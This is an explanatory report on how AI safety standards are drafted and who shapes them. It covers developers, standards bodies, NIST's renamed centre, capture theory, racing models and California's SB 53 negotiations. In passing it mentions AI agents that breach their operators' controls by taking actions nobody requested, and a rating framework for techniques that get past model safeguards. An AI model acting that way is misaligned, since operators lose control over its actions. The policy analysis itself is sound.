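# Who shapes AI safety standards, and how their incentives affect what the standards require

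## What AI safety standards are, who writes them and what force they have

An AI safety standard is a written, agreed set of requirements that an AI model or the company that makes it can be checked against. The standards with the highest stakes apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Anthropic's Claude. They deal with severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or getting around its operators' controls.

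Most AI safety standards are formally voluntary. Governments write some, standards committees write others, and developers write many themselves. Developers also help write much of the rest, because they know the technology best and outsiders see little of what happens inside their companies. But a company that helps draft its own obligations has reasons to keep them light. How much this matters in practice depends on how each document is drafted and what law applies to it.

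### Standards, frameworks, codes, certificates and audits

People in AI policy use the word "standard" loosely. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have promised the White House that they will each have "minimum internal standards" for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. An internal standard is a rule that a company sets for itself. In the stricter sense, a standard is a text that several parties have agreed on, usually in a committee with formal procedures.

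ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on managing the risks of AI, meets the stricter definition but requires rather little. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, found that it requires companies to document the consequences of risks and decide which risks are acceptable, without meaningful guidance on how to do either. By contrast, the European Commission's specification for medical tests for HIV or the COVID-19 virus, which they also describe, sets how many experiments to run, whether laypeople or experts should administer the test, and what scores the test must exceed.

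A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. OpenAI, for example, wrote its Preparedness Framework and can rewrite it. Some researchers call these documents frontier safety policies. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) describe European rules and US state rules as converging on their use, and recommend that China make them compulsory too.

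The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a company framework and a law. Independent experts drafted it, and developers choose whether to sign. Developers that follow the code can use it to show that they meet the EU AI Act's requirements for makers of general-purpose models.

Certification and auditing both check a company against a standard. In certification, a third party formally states that a company, process or product meets the standard. Certifiers already do this for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage their AI work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit of a frontier developer as a rigorous check by outsiders, who test the developer's claims about safety and security and compare its models and conduct with the standards that apply. This requires more access than certification, because auditors need "deep,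 secure access" to information that the company does not publish. An internal audit department of the kind that *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines may have as much access, but its staff work for the company they are checking.

The six companies also promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. That is a month before the deadline for the internal standards, so an auditor could start work before the company has finished the standards to audit against. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

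### The drafting bodies

The main drafters, and the people who sit in each, are:

- The developers themselves. Their own staff write the safety frameworks, and their employees and comments turn up in most of the other bodies on this list.
- The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with industry backing whose tasks include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined.
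- CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. Experts from national standards bodies, many of them company employees, sit in their joint AI committee, JTC 21. CEN-CENELEC gives the committee two jobs: adopting suitable international standards and writing European ones to support EU law.
- ISO and IEC, the two international organisations behind ISO/IEC standards. Their members are national standards bodies, which nominate experts from industry, government and universities to a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42.
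- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Government staff write its guidance, after workshops and public comment.
- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Its officials organised the drafting of the code of practice, and they supervise the developers that the code concerns.
- TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Officials, state research institutes, universities and Chinese technology companies sit in it, under the supervision of the country's internet regulator.

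Unlike the public bodies, the Frontier Model Forum admits only firms. Under the criteria in its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so a university or a consumer group cannot join.

Three of its members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, also hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

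NIST's AI centre has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name most writing on the subject still uses. By October 2026 it was CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI". Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that the whole federal government has adopted the new term, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate.

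The centre's name has changed since 2025, but its work has stayed largely the same. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced CAISI as industry's primary point of contact within the government and tasked it with helping companies develop voluntary standards. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the same role today. It adds that the centre should guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the body that drafts American guidance is also told to resist some other countries' rules.

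*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is typical of what the centre produces. The centre wrote it with the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. It contains ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government, for handling incidents in which an AI agent breaches its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody told it to take.

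### How a voluntary text gains force

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, takes a similar approach to NIST. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says it does not aim to "mandate requirements", but it anticipates best practice that could later inform formal standards. Voluntary texts often gain force in this way. There are four main routes, and the European one is the most formal.

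The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in broad terms. For example, it requires that people can "effectively" oversee such a system but doesn't specify what that involves. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write standards that turn these requirements into concrete steps. Once the Commission cites a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the standard becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. This means the authorities assume the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. Using the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't use it must show in some other way that it meets the law, so companies have a strong reason to follow the standard.

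The code of practice has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Developers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, but signing it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

Legislatures can also refer to outside texts in a statute. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. The last phrase could plausibly cover a report from the Frontier Model Forum, which would mean that developers write some of the material the law refers to. A Texas law of the same year gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk management guidance for generative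 AI or a comparable framework.

A standard can serve as evidence in a negligence case, which depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Judges and juries look at what comparable companies do, and a published standard makes that easy to find. A plaintiff can cite it to show which practices the company skipped, and the company can cite it to show which ones it followed. In American law, following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost barges in a storm that radio forecasts had warned about. The tugs had no working radios, and hardly any tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand still found against the owners, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". An AI developer that met an undemanding standard could face the same argument.

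A customer can make a standard a condition of purchase, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover, without involving a court or legislature. The US government is a large customer, and NIST lists an agreement under which its AI centre supports the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has built insurance for AI agents around its own standard, AIUC-1. Commercial pressure can work quickly, but it serves the interests of whoever applies it. A buyer worries mainly about its own losses, and an insurer about claims up to the policy limit, which would be far below the cost of a catastrophe.

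### Capture, and standards that record current practice

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or rule-makers come to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler put forward the best-known version of the idea in 1971, arguing that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly depart from the public interest because of the industry's own intent and action. By that test, a committee full of company employees or a weak rule does not prove capture without evidence that the companies changed the text and that the change harmed the public.

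A standard merely records current practice if leading developers already met all its requirements when it was adopted. Anyone with good enough information can determine this by comparing the standard's text with what the companies were doing at the time, without knowing who lobbied whom.

Honest drafters can easily produce such a standard. Suppose a committee of civil servants and academics, none with ties to industry, has to write rules for testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The science is young and only a few companies have run many of these tests. The committee may well write down what those companies do because it has no firmer basis for its rules. The Frontier Model Forum gives much the same reason for the limits of its report on testing for dangerous capabilities, which it calls "a snapshot of current practices" in a rapidly advancing science. Its guidance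 on third-party assessments also outlines practices among member firms. Government bodies publish such surveys too. NIST drew on workshops and a literature review for one of its 2026 reports, with the stated aim of identifying current practices and challenges.

A standard that records current practice can bring slower companies up to the level of the leaders and make it harder for a leader to drop a precaution when competition intensifies.

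Capture can also produce a standard that requires more than current practice, if the extra requirements fall mostly on rivals. American toy regulation came close to this. After a wave of recalls over lead paint in 2007, Congress required makers of children's products to have outside laboratories test them. Mattel, the company behind some of the largest recalls, won approval in 2009 to test in its own laboratories under an exception in the law, while small workshops had to pay outside ones. The law went well beyond earlier practice but left the biggest firm with an advantage. This may not have been capture, since children did get better-tested toys. A rule for AI that only a company with billions of dollars could satisfy would raise the same suspicion.

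Two questions therefore apply to every case. Who could change the text? And did it require anything that leading developers were not already doing?

Identifying who shapes a safety standard requires knowing each participant's role, because some people may only comment while others draft, vote or approve. Two documents that were open for comment in early December 2026 show the difference. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives someone attempting a dangerous task. Anyone may respond until 22 February 2027, and NIST then decides what to change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* also invites comments, until 21 December, on a method for rating techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. But the Forum will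 review those comments "in consultation with our members", who are the companies whose safeguards the method concerns.

The second question should be answered by comparing the standard with what leading developers were doing when it was adopted, because a precaution that was new one year may be routine the next. Developers' published frameworks are only a partial guide to what they do, since a company may do more or less than it has promised. The answer can also differ from one promise to another in the same document. One of the promises to the White House was to form an internal team by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have employed safety researchers for years, so this probably changes little for them. Hiring an outside auditor could change much more, depending on what the auditor is allowed to see.

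## What developers, regulators and auditors gain from a standard's wording

Suppose a committee wants outsiders to test every frontier model before release. It could require developers to "maintain a documented process for external testing". Or it could require that testers chosen by a regulator spend at least 400 hours on the model, with its safeguards switched off, and publish their findings. A developer could meet the first requirement with a few pages of text and one friendly contractor, while the second could delay a launch and make embarrassing results public. Developers, regulators and auditors all have reasons to prefer one wording or the other, many of which have little to do with safety.

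### What developers want

A developer mostly wants a standard that is cheap to follow. Testers' fees are probably a smaller cost than the delay testing causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Many of the possible harms from a release fall on third parties, so a developer that counts only its own losses will tend to stop testing too early.

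Developers also want legal protection. A standard can serve as evidence in a negligence case, so a company benefits from a precise requirement that it can prove it met, but precise requirements are also harder to evade. A cautious legal department would probably prefer a short, specific list of things the company already does, plus a clause saying that anyone who completes the list has taken reasonable care.

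If a standard lets developers withhold "sensitive" information, outsiders usually can't tell whether they had a good reason for withholding it. A description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker, but it could also help a rival, a plaintiff or a journalist, and a developer could use the clause to keep it from any of them.

A leading developer may want stricter rules than its rivals do. If it already tests each model for 800 hours, a rule requiring 800 hours costs it nothing extra, but competitors that test less have to catch up. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into regulation because this lets them avoid new spending and forces competitors "to be operating at that level".

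Fixed costs add to the advantage. A compliance programme costing $5 million a year would take a tenth of a start-up's $50 million revenue, but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August, according to figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). Even so, a leading developer has some reason to keep the requirement below its own practice, because it may want to cut back that practice when a rival gets close.

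### A floor that no developer would adopt alone

Companies can also share an interest in a rule that none of them would follow alone. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one version of this problem, in which a single supplier provides a language model to several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The supplier first decides how much safety training to do. The firms then bargain with it over fees, add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Only the firms pay when a chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The supplier gains from safety only through the higher fees it can negotiate for a safer model.

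Because the firms keep part of that gain, the supplier may do less safety training than would maximise the industry's total profits. Suppose the supplier charges by subscription and can capture half the gain, 10,000 of its training examples are worth as much as 100 of a firm's own, and the firms also do some training themselves. By Tsoy's formulas, the supplier then does only about a quarter of the safety training that would be best for the industry's profits. The firms would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates its fee separately, after the supplier has chosen how much training to do. A moderate legal minimum can therefore raise the industry's profits, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

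This helps to explain why companies might welcome a minimum level of safety that none would pay for alone, but the model has no rival developers and leaves out catastrophic risks. In the model, competition pushes downstream firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because a firm with fewer costly accidents can take business from the others. Competition may therefore improve safety where a company bears the cost of its own failures.

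Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models rival developers directly. Three of them each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three. A developer will accept one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

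Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures (N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5), this comes to 8.3%. If the three decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, because one of them will win the prize however fast they all go.

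In the racing case, the developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. But each would then gain by speeding up again, so they wouldn't keep a voluntary promise to go slowly. If only one developer slows down, the industry gets just part of the benefit.

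These numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research. The result also depends on the assumption that extra months let safety researchers make later models less dangerous. The conflict between what each developer would choose and what all would prefer is more believable than the exact figures.

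Gan's model also suggests that a standard can lose some of its effect if it covers only one kind of precaution. When a rule raises the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, developers respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. The model probably exaggerates this response, since its developers earn nothing from serving customers and lose nothing by moving that share of computing power into research. Still, Gan draws a similar lesson about the companies' September promises to the White House, which include safety audits but no limit on speed.

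Developers might sometimes restrain themselves without any rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that watch and respond to each other's progress. The firms race when the danger is low enough. When it is high enough, racing is no longer stable and they can hold each other back. In between, either outcome is possible. Each developer wants secrecy for itself, but restraint becomes harder if the firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

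Developers may also benefit commercially from a shared minimum standard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) compares frontier AI to nuclear power and argues that a mandate could raise developers' profits by preventing an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, which would destroy public trust in the whole industry. Some developers now ask for binding rules. In June 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with compulsory technical testing of frontier models. A company could sincerely want such a rule and also expect to do better under it than its competitors.

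### What regulators and auditors want

A regulator needs rules that it can enforce and defend, but it usually knows less about the technology than the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists this knowledge gap among the conditions that make capture more likely, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. In frontier AI, developers hold most of the data.

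*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act gives industry a substantial role in shaping standards and codes of practice, and that enforcement depends on the authorities' resources. An understaffed authority has reason to prefer requirements that its officials can check by reading documents. If it also relies on developers to volunteer unreleased models for testing, it has reason to avoid disputes with them over wording.

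Governments worry about competitiveness too. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, analysed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they classify as mechanisms of capture. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires lighter regulation. As Birhane and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't measure how often these arguments change a rule.

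Pressure on officials can reverse quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Trump administration publicly championed deregulation, yet intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models because of fears about cyberattacks. Flexible wording benefits an official who might face demands for leniency and then, a few months later, for a ban, because it can support either response.

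Auditors want to be hired again, often by the company they are checking. They also want criteria they can check quickly and without an argument. An auditor can confirm in an hour that a company has a plan for handling incidents, but finding out whether the plan would work might take weeks of drills, and the company could dispute the result. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of about five years of research, warns that such rules can lead to "symbolic compliance", in which companies adopt documents and review processes that satisfy a regulator without changing what they do. But auditors also have some reason to want stricter standards. These require longer audits, which bring in more fees, and an auditor that approved a company shortly before a disaster could lose its other clients.

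A requirement to have a documented process suits all these parties fairly well. The developer can meet it cheaply without revealing much, the regulator can defend it, and the auditor can check it in a day. Honest drafters may also choose it because a fixed number of hours could soon be out of date.

### An illustration: voting on hours of testing

To see how committee rules affect a standard, suppose five developers do 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours of outside testing before each release. They meet to set a minimum that will bind them all, and each votes for its own current level. Serving the public interest would take 1,200 hours.

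| Who votes | Rule | Required hours |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers | Any member can block | 0 |
| Five developers | Majority | 200 |
| Five developers and four outsiders | Majority | 800 |
| Five developers and six outsiders | Majority | 1,200 |

If any member can block a proposal, the developer that does no testing blocks any requirement above zero. Under majority rule, the result is the median of the members' preferred levels, which here is 200 hours. A proposal to raise the requirement to 400 hours wins only two of the five votes, as does a proposal to cut it to 100.

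Four outside members who all vote for 1,200 hours raise the middle vote to 800, which is what the most careful developer already does. The result cannot exceed 800 while developers hold a majority, and it reaches 1,200 only when the outsiders outnumber them.

The example assumes that the committee chooses a single number, that everyone votes honestly and prefers results closer to their own level, and that no requirement exists if the members don't agree. It also assumes that the outsiders know the right answer. Real committees depart from these assumptions in ways that can raise or lower the result.

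Developers may not vote for their current level. Suppose each would accept a common floor 300 hours above what it does now, provided its rivals had to meet it too. The votes become 300, 400, 500, 700 and 1,100, the median rises to 500, and even a committee where any member can block would settle on 300. But the developer that does 800 hours might vote for only 400, to keep the freedom to cut back later.

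Many standards committees work by consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This is closer to a veto than to a majority vote, although a single company may not be important enough to block a text. Whoever judges whether an objection counts therefore has considerable influence over the outcome.

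Committees negotiate over words as well as numbers. The developers could agree to 1,200 hours "where appropriate" and give up very little. The outside members may disagree with one another or lack the time and money to attend every meeting. If the standard is voluntary, outvoting the developers may achieve nothing, because they can decline to adopt a text they dislike. Outside members have more power when a law backs the committee's decision.

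### What interviews and public comments show

The study by Wei and colleagues is the main empirical account of how AI companies influence American policy. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

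In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts raised agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they treat as normal. Interviewees gave the example of companies' own safety policies, which can become the starting point for regulation. They also said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where companies have most of the information and civil society groups struggle to keep up.

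Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13 interviews. Academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding or access to computing power, came up in 10. Information management, meaning the selective release of facts, came up in nine. For example, OpenAI chose to disclose less about GPT-4 than about earlier models. Only one expert, at a European think tank, suggested that companies might be deliberately stalling the work of standards bodies.

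Interviews suit this subject because much of the influence leaves no public record. A former staffer can describe a private dinner that appears in no lobbying register. But the counts only show how many interviews included a mention of a channel. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it changed any clause. The table of channels may also have prompted some of the answers. No interviewee was working at a company developing general-purpose models at the time, so the companies' own account of their motives is missing. Although they were concerned, most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

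Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 sets of proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US agencies. Comments from universities, government bodies and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in these comments. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more law and government material than individual businesses did.

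Tran and colleagues find little sign of capture through public comments alone. That seems right, but companies could still have influence in other ways. A business with good access to officials may not need to make its best arguments in public comments. Citations of comments are also a poor measure of persuasion. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

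### Bootleggers and Baptists

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would make AI rules too weak. The theory that the economist Bruce Yandle named "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 gives a reason to fear that it could make them too strict. The name refers to American laws that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could use the Baptists' moral arguments to justify laws that also benefited the bootleggers.

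The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. In its account, safety advocates are the Baptists and big developers are the bootleggers. Neither group has to be insincere or even cooperate with the other. Public fear of AI makes strict rules popular, and large companies then shape the details so that the costs fall mainly on smaller firms and newcomers.

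R Street argues that incumbents have a motive to seek protection because competition is fierce. Leadership has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. This is decent evidence that incumbents would like protection, but it also suggests that they haven't obtained much of it yet. R Street prefers private governance, in which insurers and other private bodies compete to offer trustworthy rules. That could work where customers suffer the harm and can switch to a safer product. It would do less for people harmed by someone else's misuse of a product they never bought.

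David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it could easily follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece, compares this to brand-name drug companies designing an approval process so costly that makers of generic drugs can't enter the market. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain revenue or level of spending on training.

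Those exemptions weaken the charge for small start-ups, but they don't settle it for a well-funded newcomer or for a company that publishes its model's weights, the files that let anyone run the model. A company that publishes weights can't monitor every user or recall the model later, so a rule requiring either would burden it much more than it would burden Anthropic.

In Wei and colleagues' interviews, the concern was mostly that rules would be too weak. Only three of the 17 interviews covered the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One said developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That was reasonable in early 2024, but Anthropic's revenue has since made it out of date. The other argued that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model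 costs a billion dollars anyway, which is still a good point about frontier models.

Records of the changes that each company requested would be better evidence for choosing between the two theories than its public support for a strict rule, which could reflect sincere concern, a wish to burden rivals, or a plan to weaken the text later. A company that wants weak rules will try to remove whatever is costly to itself, while one that wants protection from competition will defend requirements that cost its rivals more, and may oppose cheaper ones that would make the public just as safe. Private requests matter most, because Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

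Researchers could also compare the cost of compliance across large developers, start-ups and publishers of open models, and check whether fewer new companies enter the market after a rule takes effect. They would still need to know whether the rule reduced risk, because a costly test that prevents serious accidents may be worth having even if it helps the biggest companies.

Both theories could be right about the same standard. If the five developers in the example adopted an 800-hour requirement, the leader would pay nothing extra and a newcomer might struggle to comply, yet it would fall 400 hours short of what the public needed.

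## Company safety frameworks and the state laws built on them

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Under such a framework, a developer lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for them, and says in advance which safeguards it will add if it finds them. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

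At first, no law required AI companies to write safety frameworks, and each company chose its own list of dangers, tests and safeguards. In 2025, California passed a law making frameworks compulsory for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three laws leave most of a framework's content to the company that writes it.

### The Seoul commitments and what companies wrote

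In May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies' strongest promise is not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below set thresholds.

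Each company sets those thresholds itself, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may also change its approach as the science develops, if it explains the change publicly. A company could therefore keep the strongest promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, ten of which were among the sixteen that signed the commitments in Seoul. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on the list ten months after the deadline. The commitments contain no penalty for failing to publish a framework.

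METR also counted how many of the twelve frameworks contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
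| Tests that draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Every company explained how it would revise its framework, but five did not commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. Without that commitment, a company could test a model half-heartedly and never find that it had reached the framework's threshold.

The counts don't measure how firm each promise is. OpenAI and xAI both count as having capability thresholds, but OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. xAI's describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". OpenAI's wording is firmer, although OpenAI still decides what is sufficient.

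### SB 1047 and SB 53

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, did not rely on the companies' own promises. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and commissioned a group of experts to propose another approach. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out the group's principles and summed them up as "trust but verify". Wiener then wrote SB 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025.

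SB 53 applies most fully to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally.

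The law doesn't set a minimum for any of the ten. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that examined the bill, told her colleagues that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and then "they will have to follow them", according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

The table compares the two bills. It draws on two analyses by the committee's staff and on the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

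| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year, by an independent auditor | None |
| Safety duties | Take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, be able to shut the model down, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish a framework and follow it |
| State body | A Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, update which models the law covers and set auditing standards | The Department of Technology recommends new definitions to the legislature each year |
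| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence | $1 million per violation |

The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 is in developers' safety duties. SB 1047 would have let a court consider whether a developer's precautions were reasonable, regardless of what the developer had written about them, while SB 53 lets a court consider whether the developer followed its own written safety framework.

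SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's maximum for a first offence would have been $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its August 2026 revenue rate. Bad publicity from a violation could still hurt a company more than the fine.

Newsom's veto message explains only some of these changes. He objected that SB 1047 selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous. He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" even to basic uses of a large model. SB 53 has lighter standards, but it still selects models by size and adds a test of the developer's revenue. A later bill before the same committee revived the idea of a state body, proposing a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission.

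Supporters of SB 53 said that it mostly required what leading developers were already doing. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies called the requirements on large companies "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Supporters were trying to win votes, so they had a reason to make the bill sound easy to comply with, but its text largely supports their claim.

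The law's main additions require developers to report incidents to the state and to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They also bar developers from punishing staff who report serious dangers, and a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as criticism.

### Who asked for what in California

SB 53 briefly had an audit clause, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added to the 8 July 2025 draft on 16 July with Wiener's agreement. *SB 53* (2025), the committee's staff analysis for that hearing, notes that the expert group had recommended independent assessment, and compares relying on developers' own assessments to letting students grade their own exams. Audits would have started only in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

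The clause was well designed in one respect, because a developer could not have passed simply by writing a protocol (the draft's word for a framework) too vague to violate. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had followed its protocol, and also any part too unclear for the auditor to tell.

The audit clause had been removed by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated 11 September, lists the removal first among changes made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener told the hearing that he had worked with "stakeholders including the administration", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, another sponsor, also described negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders. Neither man said who wanted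 the audits removed, and the analysis doesn't specify this either.

Other changes are easier to trace. A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the legislature about the July draft, before the committee had added audits. Several of its requests can be compared with the September text:

| The coalition's request in July | The bill in September |
|---|---|
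| Don't require developers to describe their procedures in "specific detail" | They describe their "approaches" |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covers | The Attorney General loses the power, and the Department of Technology gives advice instead |
| Don't count contractors as employees in the whistleblower rules | Contractors lose protection |
| Penalise false statements only if they are intentional or reckless | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |
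| Exclude risks from publicly available information | Largely excluded |
| Select models by risk, not by the developer's size | Not adopted |
| Allow flexibility in the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents | Not adopted |

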